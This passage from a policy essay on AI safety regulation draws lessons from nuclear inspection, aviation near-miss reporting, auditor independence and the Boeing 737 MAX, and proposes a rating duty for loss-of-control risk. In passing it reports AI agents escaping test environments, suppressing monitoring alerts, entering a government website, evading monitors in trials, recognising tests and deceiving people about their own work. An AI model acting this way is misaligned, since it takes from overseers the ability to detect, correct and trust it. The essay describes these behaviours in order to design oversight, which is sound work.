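SAFA as reported lacks most of what made INPO effective. It has no regulator behind it, and nobody has said what would happen to a member that failed. Meta and many developers of open models would also probably stay outside the first assessments, according to 李's Chinese news report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products and has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

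Commercial rivalry also makes it harder to use inspectors borrowed from other companies. In the 1980s a utility in Ohio didn't compete for customers with one in Georgia, so it could let an engineer from Georgia walk around its plant. OpenAI would hesitate to let a Google engineer watch it train a model. A serious accident at one AI company would hurt the others' reputations, but they could also gain its customers. The chemical companies in Responsible Care shared a reputation too, and that alone didn't get them to cut pollution faster.

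SAFA could still borrow INPO's focus on how people work. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Executives can use the grades to compare their companies with rivals, but the grades are based on what each company has promised in writing. An INPO-style team would spend two weeks checking whether testers had time to follow up a strange result and whether anyone had listened to them.

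### Reporting near misses

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had a routine way to warn TWA's.

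The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports. Its analysts read each report, phone the pilot if something is unclear, and remove anything that could identify her. They send her a dated slip with her name on it, which is the only record that she filed. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix it.

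The pilot gets limited immunity in return. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if she meets these conditions:

- she didn't break the rule deliberately;
- the event involved no crime or accident and didn't show that she was unfit to fly;
- the FAA hasn't found her in violation during the previous five years;
- she reported the event within ten days.

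A pilot therefore has a selfish reason to report quickly, whatever she thinks of aviation safety as a cause. The programme now receives around 100,000 reports a year. These reports can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report, and a surge may mean only that a union reminded its members about the immunity. It is also impossible to say how many crashes the programme has prevented, since airliners and air traffic control improved enormously over the same decades.

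AI companies have many near misses to report, such as the escapes California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI. California's incident reports go to a state office, while its Attorney General enforces the law. This separation gives less protection than the one in aviation because the law doesn't promise immunity in exchange for reporting.

Australia may try something closer to the aviation model. After an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, a government review recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The government accepted the recommendations in November 2026 and announced plans for a frontier AI regulator the same day. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement did not mention limits on how officials could use what companies disclose.

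For AI, the law would have to settle whether the immunity covers the engineer or the company. A pilot can describe her own flight from memory, but an engineer who describes an escaped agent may reveal her employer's secrets, so she needs protection from her employer more than from the state. The company needs less protection, because if reporting shielded it completely, it could run reckless tests and avoid penalties by reporting each escape within ten days. Aviation's exceptions for accidents and deliberate violations are a sensible starting point for limiting the immunity.

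### Whistleblowers

A near-miss report usually describes the writer's own mistake. Someone who wants to accuse her managers needs a different kind of protection, and few AI employees had strong protection by December 2026.

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only staff responsible for critical safety risks, and New York's law has none. Europe has gone further, at least formally. The European AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, and the EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI employees nationally. But Congress still had no federal framework for AI in September 2026, when OpenAI asked for one, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

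Companies can discourage criticism without dismissing anyone. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage the company and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. For an engineer with most of her savings in the company's shares, the threat of losing them could matter more than any right to sue for wrongful dismissal.

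Protection also does little for people who object to the whole enterprise. Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, warned publicly in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, days after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a similar warning. A hotline can help an engineer who knows that a test result is false, but it offers little to someone who thinks the company should stop building the model.

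### Outside evaluators inside the company

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has had outside teams test its models before release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, these teams use their own methods to test early versions of a model. They learn how the model behaves, but not necessarily how the company decides what to do about it.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", as ETV Bharat quotes him, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. An evaluator with such access could read an engineer's request for another week of testing and the manager's reply. The evaluator could also compare the company's official framework with what release teams do, which is the best way to detect decoupling.

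Both pledges were voluntary, and much depends on details such as whether the company can end the arrangement after a critical report. By December, other commitments had deadlines. The signatories of the White House accord, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. In November, ten AI companies backed a declaration in Paris that commits them to allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign and that enforcement is unclear.

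Auditors have a reason to please the companies that hire them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random part of the sample, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited polluted less.

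The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also far easier than judging whether a model might deceive people. But a difference this large is a strong reason not to let AI companies choose their own auditors.

Evaluators who stay for years can grow too friendly with their hosts, even if somebody else pays them. The NRC always has inspectors stationed at reactors, but it moves each one after at most seven years to prevent this. An AI evaluator might also hope for a job at the company she evaluates, which could pay several times her salary, so a ban on joining it for a year or two after she stops evaluating it would help.

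### Starting with persuasion

A regulator who gets a bad report from an evaluator has to decide how hard to respond. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), proposed starting with persuasion and escalating only if it fails. They drew the options as a pyramid, with the most used, conversation and advice, at the base. Warnings, civil fines and criminal charges come next, and suspending or cancelling a company's licence is at the top. When the company cooperates again, the regulator moves back down.

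Ayres and Braithwaite thought that a regulator that starts with punishment insults people who meant to comply and teaches them to resist, as Bardach and Kagan saw among factory managers. But a regulator that only persuades will fail with companies that care only about money. Escalating from persuasion to punishment is meant to work on both groups without the regulator having to know in advance which it faces. The possibility of a severe penalty also makes the early conversations more productive, because both sides know where a refusal could lead.

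The evidence for the theory is mixed. *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009), by Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker, surveyed large Australian businesses about their dealings with the competition regulator and found only limited support for the theory's main claims. The theory is also difficult to test because regulators rarely follow the pyramid exactly.

A repeated game shows when escalation should restrain a company that cares only about money. Suppose skipping a safety review saves it *g* today, and the regulator notices and responds with strict inspections that cost it *L* every year from next year on. If the company values a dollar next year at *δ* dollars today, it does better by cooperating when

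δL/(1 − δ) > g

With invented figures of $5 million for *g* and $2 million for *L*, a patient company with a *δ* of 0.9 would lose $18 million in today's terms by skipping the review, so it would cooperate. A company that expects the AI race to end in a year or two might have a *δ* of 0.5. It would lose only $2 million, so it would skip the review. The deterrent would be even weaker if the regulator failed to notice or forgave the company after a year.

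AI regulators also have too few steps on the enforcement pyramid. California can seek a fine or a court order, but it can't suspend a developer's licence because developers don't have one. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei has called for a federal agency, modelled on the FAA, that could block a release. A regulator with that power could begin with a phone call when it noticed a missing risk rating. If the developer ignored the call, the regulator could issue a public notice, and only then delay the next model.

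Persuading first is a poor rule for the worst dangers. A regulator who finds that a model can already escape its test environment shouldn't spend a month trying to persuade the developer to fix it. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that some violations are too serious for regulators to begin with persuasion.

### Writing the rules and judging one's own work

Letting engineers help write safety rules, as biologists did after Asilomar, risks capture, in which the rule-making body comes to serve the companies it oversees. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, so he has his own reasons to object, but his concern about who writes the rules is fair.

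The problems in the Boeing 737 MAX case, often cited as an example of regulatory capture, lay more in deciding whether the design complied with the rules than in writing them. The FAA delegates much of that work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told the Senate that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

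Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A false reading from one sensor could set it off. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of a House transportation committee investigation, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's software activated unexpectedly. The pilot called the result catastrophic. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee also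 found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing also told regulators that the system's good record on an older military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety, although the version on the MAX worked differently in important ways. An AI developer could make the same argument about a new model that resembles one already on the market.

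The Boeing engineers who did work for the FAA probably cared about safety as much as anyone in the industry. But the arrangement left them dependent on managers who wanted the aircraft finished, and gave them little reason to think that speaking to the FAA would help. In 2020 Congress made it illegal for managers to interfere with this work, and gave the FAA more say in who does it.

An AI regime could let engineers help write a test but not decide whether their own company passed it. Drafting groups should include people from several companies and some people with no stake in any of them. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to give public interest groups a seat in negotiations and access to the same information as the regulator, so that outsiders would see any friendly deal between regulator and company. Hassabis would put independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on the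 standards body's board. Critics with a minority of the seats could lose every vote, so publishing their objections would matter as much as giving them seats.

### Software that does the paperwork

The developers in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's workshop cared least for the documents that seemed to help only inspectors. AI may soon write such documents. O'Keefe and Frazier say they usually disagree with each other about how strictly to regulate AI, but in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) both expect future systems to run safety tests, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators at low cost.

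One proposal is to use "automatability triggers", under which a law would take effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it below a set cost. This would answer the complaint that rules favour companies with many lawyers, but a danger could arrive before the cheap compliance tools do. The proposal also distinguishes administrative costs, such as writing reports, from the cost of redesigning a product. Software could sharply cut administrative costs without making a company any more willing to pay for a redesign.

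The earlier model of audited and unaudited effort gives a rough idea of what staff might do with the time they save. With strong audits and a conviction *c* of 1, unaudited effort *u* was 0.33. If software did all the audited work, staff would no longer be tired by it and would increase *u* until it equalled *c*. For staff with a conviction of 1, effort on the strange results that no rule covers would triple to 1. Staff with a conviction of 0.1 would put in only 0.1, since only their own interest would motivate them. Managers could also undo the gain by cutting the safety team once software wrote the reports.

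Paperwork that is easy to produce is also weaker evidence of careful thought. A careful 80-page risk assessment once suggested that somebody had spent weeks thinking about the risks, but now a company could generate one overnight. Regulators with few staff might receive more of these documents than they can read. O'Keefe and Frazier recommend automating the regulator's side too, but if one program writes the reports and another reads them, people at both the company and the regulator may learn nothing.

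The tool may itself be dangerous. OpenAI's own agents could suppress monitoring alerts, so a developer that lets its newest model report on its own incidents is trusting the system it is supposed to be checking. Regulators would do better to encourage developers to automate tasks whose results can be verified, such as keeping complete logs, and to ask a named engineer to explain the main judgements in person. If she can't answer questions about the assessment, the regulator learns something it could not have learned from the text.

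### Redesigning one duty

Suppose a law requires developers to publish a loss-of-control rating from 1 to 3 for each new model. A developer could fail to publish the rating, as OpenAI allegedly did with its own tiers. It could also publish the rating, as the law requires, but ignore it when deciding whether to release the model.

OpenAI already has some of the procedures that a better duty would need. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, OpenAI's September guidelines for training new models add written dissents and approval by senior leaders, including the head of safety. Mowshowitz would also give a veto to the board and to technical staff. The hypothetical duty below combines these ideas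 with an outside check.

| Stage | New requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Before testing** | The test team writes down which results would lead to each rating and what the company would do at each. The regulator sets minimum standards for both, and an outside evaluator keeps a dated copy. | Managers can't move the threshold after seeing the score |
| **After testing** | The team proposes a rating, states how uncertain it is, and gives the best evidence against it. | Readers can see how close the call was |
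| **Objections** | Anyone who worked on the model has five working days to object. The executive responsible for the release must reply in writing, and the board committee and the evaluator get both texts unedited. | Staff can contest the rating without leaking it |
| **Outside check** | An evaluator assigned by the regulator repeats some tests and spends two weeks on her own. | The company doesn't mark its own work |
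| **Decision** | If the ratings differ, the higher one applies until the two sides resolve the difference. | The rating changes what the company may do |
| **Publication** | The company publishes both ratings, the reasons for its decision and the number of objections. Dangerous details go only to the regulator. | Outsiders can compare companies |

In a hypothetical case, the team agrees beforehand to rate a model 2 if it evades its monitors in more than 3% of trials. The company can't release a model rated 2 with the ability to use other computers until engineers build better monitoring. The model evades its monitors in 4 of 200 trials, or 2%, and the team proposes a 1.

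Under the original duty, the company would publish the rating of 1 and release the model. Here an engineer objects that 200 trials are too few and that all of them resembled examples the model had seen in training. She is right about the number, because four evasions in 200 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The evaluator writes 100 new trials, and the model evades the monitors in nine. If the true rate for these trials were 2%, nine or more evasions would occur only about once in 5,000 such sets of trials, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. The rating changes to 2, and the company delays the release.

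The company might reply that the evaluator's tests were unrealistically difficult. That is a legitimate objection, and the two sides should debate it in writing before the release. Some delays will prove unnecessary, but if every developer faces the same few weeks of checking, none will fall behind its competitors because of it.

This duty would still miss some dangers. A model that recognises tests could behave well in both the company's tests and the evaluator's. The attack on Hugging Face also happened during testing, so a developer would need a similar, quicker check before it lets a new model run with internet access inside the company. Managers could discourage objections in ways no rule covers, perhaps by giving the dullest projects to people who file them, so the evaluator could ask staff privately whether they had held anything back.

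### Signs of conviction

A regulator who wants to know whether people at a company accept the purpose of its rules can look for behaviour the rules don't require. Any such behaviour becomes weaker evidence once companies know that someone is counting it.

| Sign | How a company could fake it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff report many near misses** | Require each team to submit ten a month, and fill the quota with trivial faults | Compare reports with the company's logs, and see whether the serious events are there |
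| **Managers delay or cancel a profitable model** | Announce a delay when the model was late or bad for other reasons | Read the messages from before the decision to see who wanted the delay and why |
| **Staff object and sometimes win** | Arrange minor objections and accept them | Ask whether an objection has ever changed a release date |
| **Thresholds tighten without a scandal** | Tighten limits that no planned model will approach | Apply the new limits to models already released |
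| **The company supports stricter laws** | Back a bill that cannot pass, or one that mainly burdens rivals | Compare its public statements with its private lobbying |

Near-miss reports are informative partly because they make a workplace look bad. Among the mines Gunningham and Sinclair studied, the two with the best safety records also reported the most near misses. If reports fell suddenly after a manager's bonus was tied to safety, that would be a bad sign, even though the company's figures had improved.

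OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the most expensive recent sign of conviction about safety. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. But Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than holding back a model that customers would have loved.

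Support for regulation is similarly ambiguous. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four Californian bills, including some it had previously declined to support, and said that the recent jump in AI's capabilities had changed its mind. Two of them, which set up a framework for independent evaluations and audits, became law the same day. But the company had just faced reports about its agents' behaviour and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reasons to look responsible. Its response when one of those evaluators first tells it to wait will be better evidence of its views, because it will be harder to fake.
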